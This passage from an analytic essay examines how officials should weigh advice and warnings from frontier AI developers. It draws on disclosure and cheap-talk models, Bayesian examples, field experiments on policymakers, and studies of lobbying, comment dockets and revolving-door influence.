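Officials should treat vague statements with the same suspicion. If a salesman says his product meets or exceeds a standard, Milgrom's buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. If a developer says a model is "below the threshold" for dangerous capability but gives no figure, an official should likewise assume it is only just below.

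Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. An hour's briefing is close to this. If a developer ran 50 tests and shows five, with a lowest score of 80, the official should assume that each of the other 45 scores is 80 or less. The five results are genuine, but the official can learn very little about the model from their average.

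All this depends on the official knowing that there is something to withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings themselves. His explanation was that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. In the AI example, let there be an even chance that the developer never ran the test. Silence now comes partly from untested models, which would score 50 on average, and partly from models with bad scores. A developer will hide any score below the cut-off t at which publishing and silence look equally good:

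t = [50 + (t/100) × (t/2)] / [1 + t/100], which gives t ≈ 41.

About two-fifths of the results stay hidden, even though the official is as suspicious as is reasonable. If the official is 90% sure the developer ran the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. A rule that made developers list the tests they had run, without the scores, would bring the cut-off to zero in this model, because withholding a listed test's score would again look bad. Near misses are harder to handle this way, because no list of them exists until somebody writes it, and an official can't tell a company that has had none from one that has kept quiet.

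Requiring companies to tell the whole truth if they say anything is a less reliable remedy. In a model by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye, as Stanford Graduate School of Business describes it, a firm that might have shared part of what it knew may respond to a ban on half-truths by saying nothing.

An official can't verify a forecast in advance, but can verify much of the evidence behind it. If a company says that models will soon break into bank networks unaided, the official could ask for the scores of successive training checkpoints, or for the forecast the company made last year. The official still couldn't verify the extrapolation, but would have to take less on trust.

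### How much a warning should change an official's mind

An official also learns from how surprising it is that a particular speaker says a particular thing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let the official think there is a 20% chance that a coming model is dangerous. If it is, the developer will warn the government 60% of the time. If it isn't, the developer will still warn 10% of the time, out of error or caution. After a warning, the probability of danger is

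(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.60.

Now let a second developer gain from warnings, perhaps because they advertise the power of its product or bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, as critics say of Anthropic. It too warns 60% of the time when the danger is real, but it also warns 50% of the time when there is none. After its warning the probability is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23.

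Both developers used the same words, and both detect real danger equally often, but the official is right to put the risk at 60% after the first developer's warning and 23% after the second's. The first developer is 6 times as likely to warn when danger is real as when it isn't, while the second is only 1.2 times as likely. Milgrom proves that news with a higher ratio of this kind is more convincing whatever the listener believed beforehand. An official who began at 50% instead of 20% would end at 86% after the first warning and 55% after the second.

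The warning still raised the second official's belief in the danger. It would have lowered the probability below 20% only if the developer warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. A company's profit from alarming the government is at most a reason for the government to change its mind less when the company warns it, not evidence that the danger is absent.

The official seldom knows these rates. If 10% and 50% seem equally likely as the rate of false warnings, the official should use their average, 30%, which puts the probability of danger after a warning at 33%. A record of past warnings would narrow the range, but frontier developers have only a short one. Silence from the first company lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 10%, while silence from the second lowers it only to about 17%.

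*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) argues that a rational decision maker may sometimes prefer biased advisers to neutral ones, even when the neutral ones are at least as easy to consult. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, arguing that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader can learn of dangers that a neutral adviser's advice can't reveal.

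Biased advice can be more useful than neutral advice. Suppose an official thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and will delay its release only if danger is more likely than not. If a neutral expert who is right 75% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous, warns of danger, the official's estimate rises to 43%. That isn't enough for a delay, so consulting the expert never changes the decision. An enthusiast for AI warns of danger only 30% of the time when it is real, but almost never when it isn't, say 2% of the time. The enthusiast's warning raises the estimate to 79%, and the official delays the release. But the enthusiast misses 70% of real dangers, so a report of no danger lowers the estimate only to 15%. Calvert doesn't claim that biased advice is always better. An official who would delay at 30% treats a missed danger as more than twice as bad as a needless delay,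 and on these figures should prefer the neutral expert. The expert's warnings would then lead to a delay and catch two and a half times as many dangers as the enthusiast's, which outweighs the extra false alarms.

### Asking a second adviser

Officials often try to correct for one company's bias by listening to another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth, with the second speaking after hearing the first. The result depends on whether the two experts are biased in the same direction.

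In their example, both experts want a higher action than the decision maker does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. The decision maker does best to rely on the less biased expert alone. Consulting only that expert leaves an expected squared error of 0.0083. If both experts speak and both influence the decision, the error is at least 0.0247, about three times as large. The more biased expert distorts the borders between the ranges, which reduces what the less biased one can credibly convey.

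This result is discouraging for an official who invites two developers to a panel on whether to restrict all developers, but it depends on each hearing the other. If two developers that both want more freedom report separately, the official could follow the lower figure. Neither could then raise the outcome by exaggerating, because the official would still use the other's figure, and neither would want to go too low. The rule fails when the second speaker hears the first, because the first exaggerates slightly, knowing that the second will gladly go along. So the House committee staff who received OpenAI and Anthropic in separate sessions in April had some theoretical support for that arrangement. Even with separate sessions, the rule fails if the companies agree on an answer beforehand, or if each is reporting on its own unreleased model, so that they are not describing the same facts.

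Advisers who lean in opposite directions are far more useful. Suppose the true value is 0.5, a developer wants the official to choose 0.1 more than that, and a critic who knows everything the developer knows wants the official to choose less. The critic speaks first, and the official follows the critic's figure unless the developer replies with one at least 0.2 higher, in which case the official follows the developer's. If the critic says 0.5, the developer gains nothing by replying 0.7, because both figures are 0.1 away from the 0.6 it wants. If the critic says 0.45, the developer can reply 0.65, which is much closer to 0.6. The critic then ends up with 0.65 instead of 0.5, so it does better by telling the truth.

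Under this arrangement the official learns the exact truth whenever it lies below 0.8, and the expected squared error falls from 0.031 with the developer alone to less than 0.001. Even a developer with a bias of 0.4, from whom the official would learn nothing alone, can help keep a critic honest. The official then learns every value below 0.2, and the error falls from 0.083 to 0.043. If both advisers are extremists, who always prefer the highest or the lowest possible action to the right one, Krishna and Morgan find that the official learns nothing from either.

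This result is hard to apply to frontier developers because few of their critics know what they know. A rival developer knows more about the technology than most critics do, and it has an opposing interest when officials are deciding whether a company's model is too dangerous to sell. But neither company has seen the other's unreleased model.

The official's own expertise also matters. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied advisers who can withhold facts but not falsify them. If the decision maker understands the subject and knows what each adviser wants, one adviser may be enough to bring out everything relevant. Otherwise, competition between advisers generally won't bring it all out, though it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed. A minister without technical staff therefore gains more from inviting a second adviser with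 opposing interests than an experienced evaluator at UK AISI does.

### Reasons to give weight to standing

None of these calculations includes the adviser's standing with government, but standing can still be relevant if it changes what the adviser knows or how likely the adviser is to mislead.

The main reason to think an adviser with an interest might tell the truth is that it expects to deal with officials again. Krishna and Morgan point to 1985 work by Joel Sobel on experts whose reputation is at stake because the decision maker doesn't know their bias. Suppose a company values today's meeting with officials at 1, the next at 0.9, the one after at 0.81, and so on, since any relationship may end. All its future meetings are then worth 9. If a lie has an even chance of coming out before the next meeting, and exposure would end the relationship, the company loses 4.5 on average by lying.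 It will therefore tell the truth whenever a lie would gain it less than that. An adviser who never expects to see the official again doesn't have this reason to be honest.

But if a lie about a licensing law is worth 100, the same relationship doesn't protect the official. A biased adviser may tell the truth about small matters for years to be believed about a large one. Officials should therefore be wary of treating a good record on routine briefings as proof that the adviser will be honest about the decision that matters most to the company.

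Concern for its standing restrains a company even less when it makes long-range forecasts. If a false statement can be exposed only after ten more meetings, the company risks only the meetings after that, which are now worth about 3.1. With an even chance of exposure, its expected loss is about 1.6. A developer's concern for its standing is therefore a better reason to believe what it says about its present models than about models three years away, although officials need more help with the latter.

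A formal role may also carry penalties. An adviser who gives false figures in a required report can be fined, while a guest at a roundtable usually can't. But the fine can be too small to deter a misleading report. If a developer expected to gain $50 million from misleading a state in such a report and had a one-in-five chance of being caught, a maximum penalty like California's $1 million would mean an expected fine of only $200,000. Penalties for being wrong, rather than dishonest, also lead honest forecasters to hedge.

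Regular contact also keeps officials up to date, which matters when a briefing can be outdated within months. An executive who is out of favour may know the same facts, but officials hear them sooner from someone they meet every month.

Finally, a continuing relationship gives officials more ways to check. They can compare this month's claim with last month's and ask for the records behind both. But in theory, better-informed officials don't always receive better advice. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that an expert's advice can become less informative when the decision maker has an independent, unbiased signal about the truth. A plausible reason is that the signal limits the damage from exaggeration, so the expert exaggerates more freely. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, found a case in which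 the listener's prior knowledge increases what the adviser conveys. Both papers concern officials who have independent knowledge of the subject. Checking the adviser's own records is different because it lets officials verify some claims that would otherwise be cheap talk.

An official could defend a moderate preference for an insider with standing if standing makes insiders more careful. Suppose the probability of danger is 20%, and two insiders each warn 60% of the time when danger is real. The first has no standing and gives a false warning 20% of the time when there is no danger, so a warning from that insider raises the probability of danger to 43%. If standing cuts the second insider's false warnings to 10%, a warning from that insider raises it to 60%. The 17-point difference is reasonable if standing has that effect. Once the official knows how often each insider gives true and false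 warnings, standing should make no further difference.

### Reasons to discount it

An adviser with standing to lose may fear displeasing the official more than being wrong. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) shows that information given to a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on that policymaker's bias. The official may then hear his own opinion repeated by someone with excellent technical access and mistake it for confirmation.

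Fear of losing access makes an adviser's reassurances less reliable, but it does less harm to warnings. Suppose an insider would normally warn 60% of the time when danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, but halves both rates because the administration dislikes bad news. A warning is still six times as likely when the danger is real, so it still raises the probability of danger from 20% to 60%. But the insider now says nothing about 70% of real dangers, and silence lowers the probability only to about 16%, instead of 10%. An official who has made it unpleasant to deliver bad news should still take warnings seriously, but shouldn't find silence very reassuring.

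An adviser with no bias can still give distorted advice for the sake of her reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) examines an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but fears looking biased. For example, an official might think an engineer is equally likely to be honest or a company loyalist who always calls the model safe. Danger is present 20% of the time, and an honest engineer always sees it. If she truthfully says "safe", the probability that she is honest falls from 50% to 44%, because a loyalist would have said the same. If she says "dangerous", it rises to 100%. She can therefore gain credibility by raising a false alarm. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. She may care about it only because she wants officials to listen to her next time.

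In an administration that suspects advisers of alarmism, the same engineer would be tempted to hold back a true warning. The temptation grows with her standing, because she has more future meetings to lose. Repeated contact with officials can therefore make an honest adviser less candid, even though it restrains a biased one.

Officials also choose who has standing. An adviser's post is some evidence of accuracy if officials chose advisers for being accurate, but only of agreement if they chose people who already agreed with them. A president who appoints five people because they think the risks are small learns nothing when all five tell him so, because he would have heard the same if the risks were large. Losing standing can be just as uninformative. The Pentagon's label for Anthropic followed a dispute over safeguards and was no reason to think the company's measurements were wrong. An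 official might reasonably ask whether the dispute had changed what Anthropic wanted from the government, and adjust for any change.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

An experiment can test the models' predictions about behaviour, though it can't refute Bayes' rule itself, because an official who ignores the rule has made a mistake. If officials use standing only as a rough guide to accuracy and interest, telling them about an adviser's record and stakes should remove most of the effect of standing. An experimenter could show two groups of officials the same forecast from speakers with the same access, record and financial interest, and vary only whether the speaker has a government post. If the post made a large difference, the officials would be giving weight to standing itself. If it made little difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because the officials might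 have reasoned well or might not have noticed the post.

A related test would give officials the same warning from companies that stand to gain from it and companies that stand to lose. Officials should find it more persuasive from a company that stands to lose. If they don't, they are ignoring motives, and a company can warn or reassure them, whichever suits its interests, without losing credibility.

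Milgrom's argument for full disclosure depends on officials treating silence as a sign of a bad result. Officials who learn that a developer ran a test and withheld the score should think worse of the model than officials who learn that nobody ran the test. If both groups think equally well of the model, a developer with a bad score has no reason to publish it, and disclosure will fail even where every published figure is easy to check.

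If the theory is right, advisers will shade what they say most when the stakes are large and checks are distant or unlikely. The German banks fit the part about stakes, since the risks they reported fell furthest when they were short of capital. Testing the theory on frontier developers would require internal documents like those from Exxon, to compare what companies expected with what they told officials. It would count against the theory if the gap between companies' public statements and their private forecasts were no larger for the distant future than for the next few months.

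If developers delay or withhold incident reports for fear of losing access, then a developer in favour with an administration that dislikes bad news should report similar incidents later, or less often, than one that has already fallen out with it. State reporting laws could supply some of the data, if regulators record both the day a company discovered an incident and the day it told them. Researchers would still miss unreported incidents, which are the most relevant to the theory.

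## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

The theory describes how a careful official would weigh advice, but real officials may be less careful. Researchers can test this by giving one randomly chosen group of officials something that another group doesn't get, and comparing what the two groups do. To influence an official, an adviser must first get the official to read a message or hold a meeting. The official may then change a belief, such as an estimate of how soon models can break into banks unaided, and then a decision.

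A company can get a hearing from officials, change what they believe or change what they decide, and people often treat evidence of one of these effects as evidence of the others. Anthropic got a hearing in May, when members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched it demonstrate Mythos. An official may meet a company he distrusts in order to question it, so the meeting alone doesn't show that he believed the company. The demonstration may also have changed what the members believed, but a member can believe everything in a briefing and still vote with the party.

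### Getting a hearing

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes American state legislators pay attention to AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, sending six versions at random in late 2021 (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some versions told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. They measured whether legislators clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

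Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, although the researchers' later article gives 30% for stories. These are relative increases, so the absolute effect may be small. If 5% of control offices engaged and a third of all offices got each kind of email, expert information would have raised the rate to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%. The standard error for a difference between groups of that size, meaning the typical size of a difference due to chance, would be about 0.7 percentage points. The 0.3-point difference between the two kinds of email would therefore be no reason to think stories work better, and even the 1.4-point gain from expert information would be only about twice the standard error.

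Technical knowledge may therefore not get a developer more attention than a good anecdote gets its rival. The experiment can't show whether legislators believed either kind of message, since they may click on a story because it is alarming or because they want to rebut it. The same think tank also sent every email, so the results don't show how legislators would have responded to the same emails from OpenAI.

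Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, so the emails were least successful with those who probably needed outside information most. Legislators in both parties were equally interested in the ethics of AI and in economic competition. That finding may be out of date, because the researchers sent the emails about a year before ChatGPT's release. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and study how such issues become partisan.

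An adviser's identity can also affect who in an office agrees to listen. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group called them "local campaign donors" in a randomly chosen third of the emails and "local constituents" in the rest. It didn't claim that they had donated to the member of Congress it was contacting.

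The wording made little difference to whether an office held a meeting. About 48% of the offices told about donors held one, compared with 43% of those told about constituents, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But it made a large difference to who came. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part in 8 of the 64 offices told about donors (12.5%) and 3 of the 127 told about constituents (2.4%), a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Because there were so few meetings at that level, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval for the ten-point difference runs from 2 to 19 points.

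Offices may have hoped for donations, or they may have taken past donations as a sign that the visitors were committed or well informed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about decisions, because only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of them had never answered the email.

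This experiment comes close to varying only the source of a message, because the visitors in both groups asked for the same thing. But donors aren't technical insiders, and having donated is different from holding a government contract or an advisory post. If a contract or post has a similar effect, a company that holds one might brief the head of an agency, while a professor with the same forecast would brief a junior assistant.

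Officials also choose what evidence to read. Nakajima (2021) asked officials in American state and local education agencies to choose between descriptions of research studies. They preferred larger studies and studies done in places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies. An official with the same preferences might choose a company's statistics on millions of users over a small controlled test, even if the test were better evidence of what the model could do.

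### Changing a belief

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured changes in Brazilian municipal officials' beliefs by asking what they thought before and after they saw evidence. They did this at conferences held by the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that includes most of Brazil's municipalities. The 764 participants came from 579 municipalities, and almost half were mayors.

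Each participant used a tablet to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. They could then bid for the result of a real trial from Colombia, Jamaica, Michigan or the United States as a whole, paying with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, under some assumptions about their value. To avoid studying only the people who most wanted the result, the researchers set the price at zero for most participants. Those who saw the result then gave a new estimate.

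When a trial's result was worse than officials had expected, they moved their estimates an average of about 31% of the way toward it, compared with about 33% when it was better. The difference had a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so there was no sign that officials preferred good news. They gave slightly less weight to results that strengthened their existing views, the opposite of what confirmation bias would predict. About a quarter of participants didn't change their estimates at all.

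Officials gave larger trials more weight, but the difference was smaller than statistical theory suggests it should be. The trial in Colombia had 1,420 participants and the one in Jamaica had 130. If sample size were the only difference in quality, the Colombian trial should have counted about 11 times as much as the Jamaican one, relative to an official's prior opinion, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. The location of the trial made no clear difference, whereas the American officials in Nakajima's study wanted evidence from places like their own.

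Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about good news. Their 400 participants came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly mid-level government staff, and the others were researchers or employees of aid organisations. In the main exercise, participants had to imagine a programme that aimed to raise school enrolment above 90%. They spread probabilities over its possible effects, saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then did it again. The researchers calculated the weight k that each person gave to the new results:

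new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate).

k is zero for someone who ignores the study and one for someone who adopts its result. Good news raised k by 0.17 (standard error 0.06) when the researchers included values from −0.5 to 1.5. When they included only values between zero and one, the increase was 0.08 (standard error 0.06), a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 55% of all values fell between zero and one, so many participants either used the sliders imprecisely or reasoned in a way the formula doesn't describe.

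The corresponding estimate for the Brazilian officials was 0.02. The gap between 0.17 and 0.02 is less than twice its standard error, so the difference may be due to chance. If the larger figure is right, the bias could add up over time. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who also gave too little weight to the precision of each result. After six studies, this participant would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased person. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

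Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But in the experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new evidence. Officials' overconfidence about AI might therefore have more to do with what they have heard before than with how they reason about the latest briefing.

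The estimates of how much people neglect precision are imprecise, and in some of the researchers' tests the effect could be due to chance. If officials do neglect precision, they will read too much into small differences. For example, they might rank Mythos above GPT-5.5 because of one extra success on UK AISI's test range. Participants responded better to precision when the researchers gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, so it might help if evaluators who brief officials stated the number of runs prominently.

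It is hard to say what would count as good news about AI. In both experiments, good news meant that a public programme worked better than expected. A company's claim that its model will double an agency's output is similar, and an official biased towards good news would believe it too readily. A warning about cyberattacks is bad news for most people but may be welcome to an official who has been arguing for a larger cybersecurity budget.

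Both experiments measured beliefs within minutes of presenting the evidence, and participants may have changed their estimates partly to please the researchers. The evidence also came from academics with no commercial interest in the answer. The officials in Brazil moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the academics' findings, but the experiment did not test how far they would have moved if the evidence had come from a company selling the programme.

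### Changing a decision

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether research changes what governments do. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented trials showing that the letters made people more likely to pay, and gave the mayors a short written summary. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them.

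Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from just below zero to about 21 points, so an effect is likely but not certain. The estimate applies only to mayors who attended because of the invitation. Most invited mayors did not attend, so an invitation raised adoption by only about four points.

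The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. In the control group, officials' estimates of how well the letters worked differed from the figure presented at the session by about seven points on average. Attendance reduced this gap by 1.4 points (standard error 0.5). Municipal tax officials' estimates also improved, though the researchers had invited only the mayors, so the information seems to have spread within town halls.

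This doesn't prove that the evidence changed the decision. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters existed, or remembered that they needed to collect more tax. A recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. The letters were also cheap and easy to send, had no obvious political opponents, and were likely to raise money the mayors wanted. If officials decided to delay a frontier model, they would face a powerful opponent in the company that built it, and they would have no template to copy.

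In their study, Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide a modest sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's plan. On average, participants gave 36.4% to cash transfers. Those who saw larger estimated effects gave 7.1 percentage points more, while those who saw less precise results gave 8.4 points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. So participants responded to uncertainty when allocating money, even if they gave it too little weight when stating beliefs. But each had only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, and none had to defend the choice to voters or a minister.

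### Experiments on the source of advice

The theory predicts that officials will give advice less weight when they know the adviser would gain from being believed. The experiments on American legislators, congressional offices, Brazilian mayors and development staff didn't test this, because none varied what officials knew about the adviser's interest.

| Experiment | Source of the message | What differed between groups | What it measured |
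|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Non-partisan AI think tank | Story, expert facts or background | Hearing |
| Kalla and Broockman | Liberal campaign group | Whether it called its members donors | Hearing |
| Hjort and colleagues, children's programme | Academic studies, at the municipalities' own conferences | Which study officials saw | Belief |
| Hjort and colleagues, reminder letters | Municipalities' association and university researchers | Whether mayors got an invitation | Belief and decision |
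| Vivalt and Coville | Academic studies, real or invented | Size and precision of the results | Belief and a small decision |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of advice from a frontier developer with an ongoing advisory role, or from any company with money at stake. Hjort and colleagues warn that officials might respond differently to research from other sources, such as local think tanks or the media. Their sessions had the support of an association the mayors trusted and researchers from well-known universities.

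Kalla and Broockman's result does not contradict the prediction, because it shows that donors got more access to officials, not that officials believed them. Greater access could also outweigh greater skepticism. Suppose that senior officials give donors' arguments half the weight they give other constituents' arguments. The donors in the experiment reached senior people about 5.2 times as often, so they would still have had about 2.6 times as much influence on them overall. If the same is true of developers, officials could sensibly discount a company's advice in every meeting and still end up closer to the company's view, because they seldom meet anyone else.

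Researchers could test belief directly by giving two groups of officials the same forecast, with one group hearing it from a speaker who holds a government post and the other from a speaker who doesn't. The test wouldn't need many officials. If officials' estimates of a danger typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, 100 officials in each group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups.

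Decisions are much harder to study. Researchers would need more than 2,000 municipalities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect like the one the invitations had in Brazil. Hjort and colleagues had about 900. Congress has only 535 members, and far fewer officials decide what happens to an unreleased model.

Researchers can collect more data from a small legislature by using several bills. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had worked for a caucus in a southern state, met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 bills. That gives up to 1,200 pairings of a legislator with a bill. In a legislature with several AI bills, a researcher could randomly assign either a company's engineer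 or a university scientist to give each briefing.

The speakers would have to give the same briefing and be equally good at explaining it. They would also have to agree with it, because attributing a forecast to a company that doesn't hold it would deceive the legislators. The company would have to take part in an experiment that might show that officials don't trust it, or that they trust it more than its record deserves.

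## Lobbying records, advisory posts and interviews

Researchers can seldom choose who advises a government, but sometimes an event changes an adviser's contacts while leaving their expertise intact. When an American senator retires or loses an election, a lobbyist who once worked in that senator's office loses a contact in power but still knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure. If clients paid only for that expertise, the lobbyist's revenue should hold steady.

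### When a senator leaves office

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, used these departures to estimate what a connection is worth. American lobbying firms have to report their clients, their fees and the names of the lobbyists on each contract. The researchers matched the reports for 1998 to 2008 with the career histories of former congressional staff, and estimated

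ln(Rᵢₜ) = αᵢ + βPᵢₜ + θXᵢₜ + γₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Rᵢₜ is the revenue of lobbyist i in half-year t, and Pᵢₜ is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist used to work for. The term αᵢ is a constant for each lobbyist, which absorbs talent, education and anything else that doesn't change. Xᵢₜ stands for experience, and εᵢₜ for everything the model leaves out. The researchers estimated γₜ separately for each party and chamber, so that a bad year for all former Republican Senate staff wouldn't look like the effect of one senator's departure. That leaves β to measure how lobbyists who lost their politician fared against similar lobbyists who didn't. In the data, 88 lobbyists lost a senator and 145 lost a member of the House.

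When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%. For the median former staffer, whose contracts brought in $760,000 a year, the drop was about $182,000. This doesn't measure lost pay, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues credited each lobbyist with the full value of every contract, including those shared with other lobbyists. Revenue hadn't been declining before the senator left, so it is unlikely that the drop reflects weak lobbyists having worked for weak senators. Revenue fell in the first six months after the departure and was still about 20% lower three years later.

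| Politician who left | Fall in the lobbyist's revenue |
|---|---|
| Senator, average | 24% |
| Senator on the Finance Committee | 36% |
| Senator on the Appropriations Committee | 31% |
| House member on the Ways and Means Committee | 35% |
| Politician on none of the main budget committees | No detectable fall |

The losses were largest where the departing politician had most power over money, as one would expect if clients were buying access to power. But the 24% doesn't cleanly separate connections from expertise, because a lobbyist who spent years in a senator's office knows which arguments that senator accepts, and this knowledge also loses its value when the senator leaves. The other 76% includes the lobbyist's ties to other politicians and staff, as well as any expertise. Fees reflect what clients think will work, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that clients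 of well-connected lobbyists got better laws.

The nearest parallel in AI is a developer that loses its standing but keeps its models. This partly happened to Anthropic when it fell out with the Pentagon, and it still knew as much about Mythos afterwards. But that is a single case, and the dispute may also have changed what Anthropic wanted from the government, whereas a lobbyist's clients want much the same thing before and after an election.

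### Subjects or politicians

A second test is whether lobbyists change subjects when a politician they know does. A health expert should keep lobbying on health even if a legislator she knows leaves the health committee for defence, while someone who sells access should follow the legislator. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008 and found that when legislators changed committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to the new subject too.

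The researchers couldn't observe friendships, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to any politician whose campaign the lobbyist had donated to. This measure misses many close ties. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to that relative.

Bertrand and colleagues also measure expertise indirectly, using how concentrated a lobbyist's work is rather than how well she understands her subjects. For each lobbyist, they calculated the share of work, by value, on each of 76 subjects, then squared the shares and added the squares. A lobbyist who divides her work evenly between two subjects scores 0.5, and one who divides it evenly among ten scores 0.1. The average was 0.34. They note that large lobbying firms employ few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

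Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than other lobbyists to belong to the opposite party. This suggests that specialists offered politicians something besides friendly company. The pattern also fits the theory that a decision maker learns more from advisers with opposing biases, though it doesn't show that the politicians learned anything.

Clients paid more for both specialists and well-connected lobbyists, but the premium for connections was more consistent. Bertrand and colleagues had made a stronger claim in a 2011 version of the paper, where they called the premium for connections "considerably larger". Lobbyists associated with a party also brought in more money when that party was in power. Specialists didn't earn more when Congress took up their subject. Instead, other lobbyists began working on it.

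These prices reflect what is scarce, which isn't always what persuades. If 500 lobbyists can explain a bill and only five can get a senator to the phone, clients will pay most for the five, even if the explanation decides the vote. With frontier AI, the knowledge is scarce too, because only a developer's own staff can describe how its unreleased model performs. The premium for connections could therefore be much smaller, or the same few executives could have both the knowledge and the connections, in which case their fees or salaries wouldn't help separate the value of each.

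Officials can also use a connection as a rough test of honesty. Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, later Speaker of the House, who wrote in 2006 that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were complete mysteries to them, and that without long-standing relationships members couldn't tell the honest ones from the rest. If he was right, some apparent favouritism is a busy official's way of judging reliability, though it works poorly for people the official has never met, who may be just as honest.

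### Written comments on AI rules

Lobbying fees show what clients value, but researchers can use written advice to see what companies tell officials. Before finalizing a rule, American agencies usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

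Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. The ratio was 2.3 for civil society groups and 1.7 for trade associations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Companies therefore weren't overwhelming regulators with references, one way an industry might take control of a technical debate. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through comments alone.

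However, a developer's most useful information may have no citation. If OpenAI told an agency how often an unreleased model had escaped a test, for example, it might have no published source to cite. A low citation count could therefore mean either that a company supplied little evidence or that it supplied evidence nobody else had. The 709 business comments also came from all kinds of companies, most of which don't train frontier models.

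The evidence on whether comments change federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. An agency may therefore cite a company throughout its explanation of a rule and still have rejected what the company proposed. Other studies cited by Tran and colleagues, however, find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

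### What interviews and news reports add

Much advice on AI never reaches a public docket, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They were studying regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a rule that companies asked for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

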